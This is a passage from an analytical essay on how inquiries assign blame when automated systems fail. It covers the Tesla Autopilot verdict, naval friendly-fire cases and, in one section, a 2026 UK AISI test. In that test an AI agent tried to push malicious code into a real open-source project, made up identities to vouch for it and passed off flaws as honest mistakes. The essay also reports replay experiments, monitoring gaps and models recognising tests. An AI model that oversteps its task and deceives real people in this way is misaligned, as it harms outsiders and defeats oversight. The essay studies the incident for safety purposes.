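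The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The division of fault did not reduce this sum, which makes up 82% of the $242.57 million Tesla owes. Each percentage point of fault added $1.29 million, so even if the jury had put Tesla's share at 10%, the company could still have owed more than $200 million.

Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation "awarded to each claimant". If that means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and has no effect here. Tesla argued that it means only the company's share, which gives a limit of $127.71 million. Under the first reading, Tesla said, a defendant 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could owe $900,000 in punitive damages. The example is extreme, but it shows how using the full figure would weaken the link between a defendant's share of the fault and what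 it pays.

### The appeal and the Banner ruling

Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The arguments Tesla made to Bloom would, if accepted, leave the company owing very different amounts.

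| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Constitutional limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
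| No punitive damages, and the harm revalued at $69 million | $22.77 million | None | $22.77 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did several business groups. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a company for including one safety technology without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such technology out. They could, but the plaintiffs' case was about limits on Autopilot, and Cadillac had sold driver assistance with a geofence and a camera.

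The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages compare the parties' responsibility for the harm, while punitive damages depend on how bad the defendant's own conduct was. A defendant with the smaller share of responsibility can still have acted recklessly.

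Tesla has a better argument in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a ruling it won in 2025. The case arose from the Delray Beach crash, in which the NTSB had listed the company's failure to limit Autopilot's use as a contributing factor. The driver's estate made much the same complaints about unsuitable roads, the steering-wheel sensor and the advertising. A Florida appeals court held that the estate could not ask a jury for punitive damages because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

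The ruling did not decide who had caused the crash, so it does not conflict with the NTSB's finding. It also does not rule out compensatory damages. But it makes the $200 million look vulnerable, since a federal court applying Florida law normally follows the state's appeals courts. Before the trial, Bloom distinguished *Banner* partly because she saw no evidence in that case that Tesla knew of the danger or could have fixed the defect. Tesla replied that Banner's estate had relied on such evidence. The Eleventh Circuit may have to decide whether the evidence in the two cases differs.

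The two sides also disagree about the risks of a safer design. Tesla argued that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other crashes. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly with nothing ahead and closed the inquiry, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". False braking therefore seems less dangerous than Tesla suggested, although more sensitive braking would presumably have caused more of it.

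### California's case over the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, could act against Tesla without a crash by showing only that the company's advertising was misleading. The DMV's case concerned the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

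An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the department. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The proposed penalty was a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December the department adopted the findings but softened the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name.

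Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The decision changed how Tesla could describe its cars, but not how they monitored drivers.

Each proceeding treated the name "Autopilot" differently. NHTSA excluded it from its 2017 inquiry, then criticised it in 2024 for inviting drivers to trust the car too much. In Miami, the marketing could help show what consumers expected but could not justify punishing Tesla. In California, using the name in marketing was itself the offence, and driver carelessness, Tesla's best defence elsewhere, was irrelevant.

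### What percentages settle

An NTSB causal statement ranks the driver's inattention above or below the car's design but does not quantify the difference, so the first item might account for nearly all of the blame or barely more than the second. The Miami jury did quantify each share for one crash, which also let it accept everything McGee, the driver, had admitted and still hold Tesla liable. Tesla complained after the verdict that McGee had accepted responsibility "from day one". The jury had evidently believed him, since it gave him two-thirds of the blame.

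But the 33% figure does not identify what was wrong with the car. The jury considered several theories of liability, and Tesla points out in its motion that the verdict does not specify which ones the jury accepted. An engineer could not tell from the figure whether to add a geofence, a camera, better braking or clearer warnings. NTSB findings are more useful to an engineer because they name the feature involved, though they do not assign it a share of the blame.

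The NTSB could add NHTSA to its causal statement for Delray Beach without excusing anyone else, because causes don't have to add up to a fixed total. A jury's shares of fault must add up to 100%. In Miami, the jury divided all of it between McGee and Tesla, which left no share for the regulator that had let carmakers sell these systems without limits on where they worked. The jury also had no natural unit for comparing the few seconds McGee spent looking for a phone with design decisions Tesla had made over several years, and it did not have to explain how it compared them.

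A jury cannot assign part of the blame to a distracted driver if the car has no driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers commercially in Austin, Texas, in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If a Cybercab hits a parked car, a jury may still have other road users or maintenance staff to consider.

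## An AI agent's misconduct in a UK government test, 2026

In late July 2026, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project and invented people to vouch for it. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well it could hack. Nobody was watching the run live, so no operator was in a position to prevent harm, as Rafaela Vasquez had been in Tempe. Investigators at AISI and Anthropic asked instead why the model had acted as it did.

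### What the agent did

UK AISI set its agents a challenge in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent hunts for a hidden piece of data. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that a machine in the range would download software from a particular project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The project's developers had no connection to the test. The agent opened an account, proposed a malicious change to the code and emailed the maintainers,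 who decide which changes to accept, while posing as a human.

An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. In response, the agent created a second identity to endorse the change. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again while appearing to correct it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent kept trying until it reached its limit on generated text. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

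The runs were partly connected. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

### How the institute and Anthropic divided the causes

The institute published its own list of causes in August, before either organisation had analysed the model in depth. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test, and its security team noticed only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Some tasks were misconfigured. The institute had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, would need that instruction.

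The list also includes the agent's persistence, but the institute had asked for that. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the agent's standing instructions, which include "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

In October both organisations published studies of the model itself. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls alignment an "additional dimension" of the incident and says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) first describes the test conditions, including open internet access and disabled safeguards, and then the model's conduct.

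| Cause | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Its own choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour | The faulty task made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible" |
| Human supervision | No live monitoring designed for the test | The safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately |
| The model's dispositions | Biased reasoning that treated real targets as simulated | Overreach, dishonesty and a kind of "momentum" |
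| The developer's training | May have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task | Better alignment training may have helped newer models |

Open internet access was clearly necessary, since an agent without a connection could not have reached GitHub, but it was not sufficient. The five other models worked under the same conditions for 44 runs and did nothing of the kind, although some of them may have been less able to. The misconfigured tasks explain less because, according to UK AISI, some agents targeted outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

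Anthropic's point about safeguards is plausible, but an earlier incident at the company gives reason for caution. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a different monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in that incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

Both investigators had a stake in how blame was divided, because the institute had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. They shared findings as they worked. The institute is giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

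### Replaying the decision

Investigators can restart an AI model from a record of its earlier work, change what the record contains, and repeat the experiment many times. They could do nothing close to this with the people in the earlier cases. After the Tempe crash, Volvo could simulate its brakes in 20 variations of the collision, but nobody could put Vasquez back in the car with a colleague beside her. Investigators also couldn't show Captain Rogers the airliner's altitude on the large screen and see whether he still fired.

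Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their work into a summary and continue from it, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers replaced misleading words in Mythos 5's summary, such as "personas" for the maintainers, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were real, that they were outside the scope of the test, and that attacking them would not lead to the hidden data.

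The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. Another AI model generated the responses to the agent's actions, and nothing reached the real internet. The researchers counted an attack as continuing if the agent prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they asked the agent what it thought about the target.

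Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 runs. But once it had about four clarifications, it said more often than not, when questioned, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers then added a section whose heading ordered the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued its attack in three of 25 runs. The researchers found those three runs concerning, but the other 22 matter just as much for dividing the blame. A plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks that information about the victim had not stopped, which supports the institute's earlier admission that its failure to include such instructions was a cause.

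With 25 runs per condition, the rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the attack rate is above 86% with 16 clarifications and about 3% to 31% with the prohibition. These intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. But the edited summary still listed the malicious change among the agent's next steps, so the model was working from contradictory notes. The prohibition was also in those notes, not in the original instructions, and it told the agent to undo what it had already done. A one-sentence prohibition in the original July instructions might have worked better or worse.

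According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's previous reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. In replays from the middle or late stages, the model stopped by itself in 2% of cases, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

The two sets of results are consistent. The agent had already opened its account and approached the maintainer when the institute's replays began, so they are closer to Anthropic's later replays. Knowing about the harm seems to matter a great deal before an attack starts and very little afterwards. Timing may not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic put the warning in the model's own reasoning, while the institute put facts in a summary.

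Anthropic's term "momentum" describes this pattern but does not explain it. The institute went further and examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. It identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models used, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file that the project kept for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. In 17%, it argued that a real test would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the outsider had to be part of the test.

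As its attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged the new evidence in those 25 runs and found that in 18 of them it suggested the maintainer was real. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that Admiral Fogarty's specialists saw in the Vincennes crew. Neither the specialists nor the institute could observe the motive, but the institute could count how often the error recurred, whereas the specialists had to infer a man's state of mind from one morning's events. The institute thinks the model is probably biased towards finishing its assigned task, but it has no access to the training records that might confirm this.

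Six of the seven models the institute compared showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. They often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

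### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

The institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. In each challenge, the agent started with notes describing failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it then attacked an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
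|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
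| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can have a low attack rate without being well behaved. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so it might have attacked more often with a higher limit.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better. When Anthropic replayed the July run with newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, none started the attack in more than 13% of replays. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

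Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers cannot easily avoid this problem, because they need a simulation to test an attack safely and more capable models are better at recognising simulations.

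A model may also suspect that the people and websites are fake, which could push the results in the opposite direction, since it may attack more readily if it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Even so, the attacks it attempted were outside the scope of its task.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such attacks as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI has found models voicing the same suspicion in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. An agent that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test may therefore still misbehave during real work.

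The measurements also depend on other models. The institute used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify what the models did. Anthropic used a Claude model to generate simulated responses in its longer replays and could not check all the automated classifications by hand.

### What the word "dishonesty" adds

Anthropic judged the agent's overreach beyond its task in the July run somewhat less serious than that in another incident it had published in September, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and the test was faulty. It judged the dishonesty worse, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty" and saying it had never seen a model manipulate real people in this way. The distinction is reasonable, because the faulty test helps explain why the agent looked for other methods but not why it invented a colleague to praise its code.

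The word is useful in a causal account because an engineer who recorded only "inaccurate output" would look for the wrong fault. Uber's software was wrong about Elaine Herzberg, but its errors were not directed at anyone. Mythos 5 produced false statements that suited its audience and changed them when someone objected.

Semafor pointed out that the agents were being tested on hacking and so were doing what was asked of them. But it also noted that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, says it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Anthropic therefore could not argue, as the Navy did about Aegis, that the system had functioned as designed. Calling the conduct dishonest meant admitting that training had failed to produce the intended behaviour.

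The word "dishonesty" does not explain what caused the behaviour. The institute's hypothesis about training offers an explanation, which Anthropic is best placed to test. "Dishonesty" also normally implies that the speaker knows the truth, and the evidence on whether Mythos 5 did is mixed. If it took the maintainers for characters in an exercise, it may have seen deceiving them as part of the exercise. Its fault would then be closer to recklessness, because it reached a convenient conclusion on poor evidence and kept to it when told otherwise.

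Moral language can also shift attention to the model, the only party with no career or liberty to lose by taking the blame. The abstract of Järviniemi and colleagues describes the model's reasoning at length but does not mention the open internet or the lack of live monitoring, although the institute had admitted to both in August. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) likewise made the model the subject of the sentence, reporting that it "engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty".

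Most outside comment came in August, before Anthropic used the phrase, and much of it already blamed the agent. *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (Callahan, 2026) reported that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, thought the findings made it more urgent. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) presented the incident as part of a growing problem of control. The Record stressed that the agent had acted "without human instruction", which is true of the deception but not of the hacking. It also noted that such incidents had raised questions about liability and containment. Cyber Daily gave more weight to the test's role, reporting that the faulty tasks had "pushed" the models towards transgressive solutions.

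Anthropic's first response had also drawn attention to the test. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for wider discussion of "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". By October it was criticising its own model in stronger moral terms than the institute used.

Despite the moral language, the institute still acted to fix its own safeguards. It announced live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, and checks that every task could be solved by the intended route. It also committed to running these tests without internet access until it has stronger controls, a change that would have kept Mythos 5 from reaching the maintainer however dishonest the model was.

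## How the reports compare

The same five questions apply to every inquiry: what the sentence stating the cause is about, which counterfactuals the investigators considered, how they described the design, whom they wanted to change, and who suffered consequences.

| Inquiry | Subject of the causal sentence | Counterfactuals | Description of the design | Who was to change | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
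| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew's stress (Fogarty); Iran (Crowe) | No F-14 label; correct altitude; reliance on Aegis data alone | "Functioned as designed" | The Navy's displays, training and crews | None for any American |
| Tornado, British board, 2004 | A Patriot missile | Waiting; a transponder reply; a wider air picture; another route | Missile criteria too broad | Mostly the RAF | None |
| F/A-18, Central Command, 2004 | Three posts that took the jet for a missile | Correct launch procedures | Little published | Little published | None announced; an Army board reportedly proposed a reprimand |
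| Tempe, NTSB, 2019 | The operator's failure to watch | An attentive operator; Volvo's braking left on | Faults normal in development; too few safeguards | Uber, Arizona, NHTSA, state officials | Operator convicted; Uber settled |
| Tesla crashes, NTSB, 2017–2020 | A lorry driver, a Tesla driver or Autopilot | An attentive driver; limits on where Autopilot worked | Let drivers disengage | Carmakers, NHTSA and others | None directly |
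| Autopilot, NHTSA, 2024 | Weak controls on driver engagement | An attentive driver; rival systems | A "critical safety gap" | Tesla | Recall of two million cars |
| Gettysburg, US Navy, 2025 | The captain's decision to fire | Action at several levels | Known faults in IFF and Link 16 | Aegis, at a cost of over $55 million | Captain left his post; penalties unpublished |
| AI agent, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2026 | The model's conduct and the test's design | Facts about the victim; a prohibition | Did not behave as intended | The institute's own tests | None published |

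Investigators seldom directed their main reforms at the cause they listed first. In its Tempe report, the NTSB listed the operator first but addressed every recommendation to an organisation. The British board named a missile as the cause but directed its main reforms at the RAF. In the Autopilot recall, the reform did match the cause, because NHTSA looks for defects in products and has one main remedy for them.

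The penalties did not depend on the number of deaths. No American was punished for the 290 deaths on Flight 655, while one death in Tempe led to a criminal conviction. This is partly because rules of engagement allow for a soldier killing someone by reasonable mistake, while no traffic law permits looking away from the road.

### A rule for both crews

The crew of the Vincennes erred by departing from the machine's data, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the machine's incorrect classification. Operators need a rule that works whether the machine or their own judgment is wrong.

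In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Admiral Crowe came close to stating a rule for when crews should verify what they hear. He wrote that a crew in combat cannot verify everything, but that officers should confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude, especially when they change the captain's understanding of the situation just as he is about to fire. Crews could follow a rule that narrow. On the Vincennes, it would have taken one glance at a display. The Patriot crew had in effect already followed it, because they challenged the track by IFF before firing.

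Their check told them almost nothing, for a reason that a little probability makes clear. A check multiplies the odds that a target is hostile by

P(result | hostile) / P(result | friendly).

An enemy missile never answers an IFF challenge. According to the Ministry of Defence, an encrypted reply would have kept the computer from classifying the jet as a missile, so a friendly aircraft shown under that symbol was almost certainly not answering either. Silence was therefore about equally likely from a friendly or a hostile target, and it did not change the crew's odds. On the Vincennes, nobody had used altitude to produce the label "F-14", so reading it correctly could have shifted the odds, though Crowe doubted that it would have shifted them far enough.

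A better rule is to check a label against evidence that did not help produce it. The Vincennes crew could have done this in seconds, but the Patriot crew had no such evidence in the van because they lacked a data link.

A simpler rule, to hold fire for longer, would probably have saved both aircraft. The British board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Flight 655 was flying at 385 knots ten miles from the ship, so it would have reached the ship in another minute and a half, still high and probably no longer climbing much, since its assigned altitude was 14,000 feet. But waiting is dangerous when the aircraft is hostile. Crowe wrote that Rogers had to act before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, to leave room for further shots and stay out of range of Maverick missiles. The rules in the Gulf and Patriot doctrine both favoured firing early.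 Neither crew could adopt such a rule on its own, and their commanders would have had to accept the extra risk to their own people beforehand.

The verdict on a crew also depends on which information investigators count. Fogarty counted only what had reached the captain, and both the Vincennes crew and the Patriot crew come out well by that standard. The Gettysburg investigators applied a stricter standard, which counted everything available. By that standard, the Vincennes crew does badly because the correct altitude was on its consoles, and the Patriot crew does much better because the wider air picture never reached the van. Officials nevertheless excused both crews. The stricter standard better measures what an operator could have done, provided it counts only what that person could have found out in the time available.

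### What "performed as designed" leaves out

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification suits the job. A finding that a machine "performed as designed" concerns only verification. It rules out a malfunction but does not establish that the design was sound.

Crowe could clear Aegis so completely because he defined its job narrowly. He wrote that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". On that definition, no misidentification could count as a failure of Aegis, even if its screens left out useful information. He conceded that the system loses much of its advantage close to an airfield, where its long-range radar gives less warning. He called this "not the fault of the system but geography", although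 commanders had chosen to operate there. Fogarty noted that naval weapons can often react faster than the sensors can evaluate a target, especially in the Gulf.

Crowe then undercut his own verdict. He and Defense Secretary Carlucci had seen a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island. To their "inexperienced eyes", he wrote, the captain ought to have some way of separating crucial information from the rest. Checking Aegis against its specification would not have revealed this weakness. Crowe recommended more human engineering of the displays.

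An instruction can also be followed correctly and still be a bad one. Crowe thought the crew's first label for the airliner, "unidentified assumed hostile", mattered more than "F-14". The sailor who applied that first label was following standing guidance in the Gulf, which required crews to apply such a label to "all" tracks originating in Iran. In his endorsement, General Crist ordered the guidance corrected, but neither he nor Crowe listed it among the causes.

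The British board avoided the phrase and judged the specification itself, saying that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles "should have been much tauter". In Tempe, the NTSB described Uber's software as developmental, with "expectations of failure". It concluded that the risk depended on the safeguards around the software, and it found those inadequate. The description could have excused the software more fully than the Navy excused Aegis, since a system expected to fail cannot fall short of expectations, but the NTSB also directly criticised one design choice, the decision not to brake hard when a crash had become unavoidable.

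NHTSA changed its position on Autopilot. In 2017 it counted in Tesla's favour that the systems had worked as designed. By 2024 it objected that drivers could do what the system required of them and still crash. Anthropic could not argue that Mythos 5 had worked as designed, because its written intentions for the model forbade the deception.

Nor does the phrase predict what happens to the operator, as the opposite outcomes for the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg show.

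### Blame in reports, newspapers and courts

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when press coverage shapes ideas of who was responsible. The Vincennes coverage only partly supports this, because the first official account pointed to the machine. Crowe told the public that Aegis had tracked a hostile aircraft flying at 520 mph, at 7,500 feet and descending, according to Time. The data tapes contradicted this, and a month later leaks from Fogarty's inquiry attributed the error to the sailors instead of the system. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* relayed reports that the radar had worked well and that the crew had erred under the stress of first combat. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says*, a congressional aide said that the leaks seemed to clear both Rogers and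 Aegis, and that some committee members were sceptical.

For a few weeks in 1988, the sailors under Rogers fitted Elish's description fairly well. The published findings, which identified no culpable conduct, then cleared them of most of the blame.

Elish's concept arguably fits the pilots of Flight 655 better than it fits the ship's crew, because the pilots had little control, received a large share of the official blame and could not defend themselves. They were flying inside their assigned airway with a working transponder, and they may not have known that the warnings were meant for them. Crowe called the aircraft's failure to respond "significantly negligent", which helped move responsibility away from the Navy. Elish usually writes about a system's own operators, but she also applies the term to outside drivers who were blamed when their cars collided with Google's self-driving cars.

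The Tornado case fits the concept badly because neither the minister, Caplin, nor The Register singled out the soldiers. Caplin said the battery had misidentified the jet while following its rules of engagement, and The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) blamed the system in its headline.

Blame for the Tempe crash shifted between the safety driver and Uber. Elish records that within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. By the time the NTSB finished its investigation, Uber was getting more attention. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) put Uber first and mentioned the driver lower down. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) named both.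 It quoted the NTSB's chairman, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. The board had still voted 3–0 for a probable cause that listed the driver first.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez ten months later, when the NTSB's criticism of Uber was already public. Elish suggests that popular ideas of fault can influence formal decisions through press coverage and official reports. That may happen, but the Tempe case can be explained without it. Another county's prosecutor had already declined to charge Uber, and a criminal court can convict only those who are charged.

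The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad had a similar result for the driver but did little to protect Autopilot. Tesla filed a recall of the system in the same month that a judge ordered Riad to pay restitution.

Some operators did break clear duties, which is a serious objection to treating them as victims of the system. Uber had banned phones, and Riad's car ran a red light while he did nothing to stop it. The Patriot crew, by contrast, broke no rule. Elish cites a 1974 scheme that helps to separate such cases. Jerome Lederer, an aviation safety specialist, objected to "pilot error" as an explanation and wanted investigators to specify the kind of error. His categories included error induced by the aircraft's design, error from ignorance, and deliberate acts contrary to good practice. Streaming a television show at the wheel belongs in the last group. The false reports of a descending airliner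 were probably induced partly by the display and partly by stress.

The objection shows that Vasquez was not a mere scapegoat, but not that she deserved all the criminal blame. She is blameworthy because she breached her duty, but her share of the blame also depends on how many other operators would have done the same and on who knew that they would. Uber knew that other operators were using their phones. Elish's concept is more useful here for judging whether Vasquez's share of the blame was proportionate than for arguing that she was innocent.

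### What shapes the findings

When the Navy investigated itself in 1988 and 2025, it judged its equipment less harshly than a reader of the full evidence would. It protected its people in 1988, but in 2025 it condemned a captain while its press summary left out the faults in his combat system. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had designed the test and could have started with the agent's dishonesty, but it published a list of its own mistakes before it had studied the model closely.

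Being a party to the inquiry may matter as much. Fogarty made Rogers, his anti-air warfare officer and his tactical action officer parties to the hearing, which in a Navy inquiry gives them the right to have a lawyer and question witnesses. The petty officers he identified as the source of the false reports appeared as witnesses. Nobody represented the airliner's pilots. Fogarty asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the flight recorder and the wreckage but did not get them. The technical account Iran had sent to the International Civil Aviation Organization became one of 318 exhibits.

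The NTSB lets organisations with technical knowledge take part in its investigations as parties. It made Uber a party to the Tempe investigation, but not Vasquez, the operator. Tesla lost its party status in the Mountain View investigation, and the NTSB listed Autopilot first in its statement of probable cause for that crash.

The reports offer only weak evidence that those absent from an investigation get the blame. The causal statements were harder on the dead Iranian pilots, Vasquez and Tesla than similar cases might have suggested, but these are few examples, and each has another explanation. For instance, Autopilot had steered a car at a barrier, and Vasquez had been looking down. Taking part in the investigation did not protect everyone either, since Uber drew heavy criticism and Crist censured one of the parties to Fogarty's investigation.

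Some explanations are easier to support than others because of which data survive. Equipment records the last seconds in great detail, and it usually captures the operator best. The tapes from the Vincennes preserved the button presses at many consoles. A camera in Uber's car captured each of Vasquez's glances, but no instrument recorded the discussions in which the company removed the second operator, or in which the Army settled on broad missile criteria. Investigators can reconstruct such decisions from memos and interviews, but this takes longer and gives less certain results. Those who studied Mythos 5 had all of the model's written reasoning, but the institute lacked the training records that might have explained it.

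A report may record a fact but leave it out of its conclusions. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty recorded in his findings of fact that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. Neither his opinions nor the two endorsements mention this, though Crowe named Iran's conduct as the proximate cause.

Investigators also tend to find problems that their own institution can fix. Fogarty recommended a study of combat stress that would consider a psychological profile for people who work in ships like the Vincennes, and Crist wanted crews of "the highest personal suitability". Both proposals concern the selection of sailors, which the Navy controls. The British board could rewrite RAF procedures but could only send its report to the Americans who ran Patriot. A criminal court can punish a defendant but cannot redesign a car. The NTSB is the exception, since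 it can address recommendations to anyone, though it cannot force anyone to follow them. This may be why its recommendations cover so much more than its statements of probable cause.

### The Tornado under a different accident model

All these investigators had to decide how far back to look for causes. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, argues that the usual way of explaining accidents biases this decision. Most investigators build a chain of events in which each failure triggers the next. They tend to stop at the operator, because it is hard to find an event that made a person decide something. A confusing display or a culture of trusting the machine is a condition rather than an event, so it has no obvious place in the chain.

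Leveson's alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system needs constraints, such as "missiles must not be launched at friendly aircraft". Each level of an organisation enforces constraints on the level below through orders, training and design, and learns from feedback whether those constraints are being met. Every controller, human or automated, acts on a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. In this account, most accidents happen when that picture is wrong.

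Her method for investigating accidents with this model is Causal Analysis based on STAMP, or CAST. Her student McCarthy applied it to the Tornado in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013).

| Step in CAST | What McCarthy did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the system and its hazards | A friendly aircraft is in range, is not recognised, and comes under fire |
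| 2. State the safety constraints | Among them, a second way to identify aircraft and a way to stop an engagement after launch |
| 3. Map who controls whom | From the jet and the battery up to the joint headquarters in Qatar |
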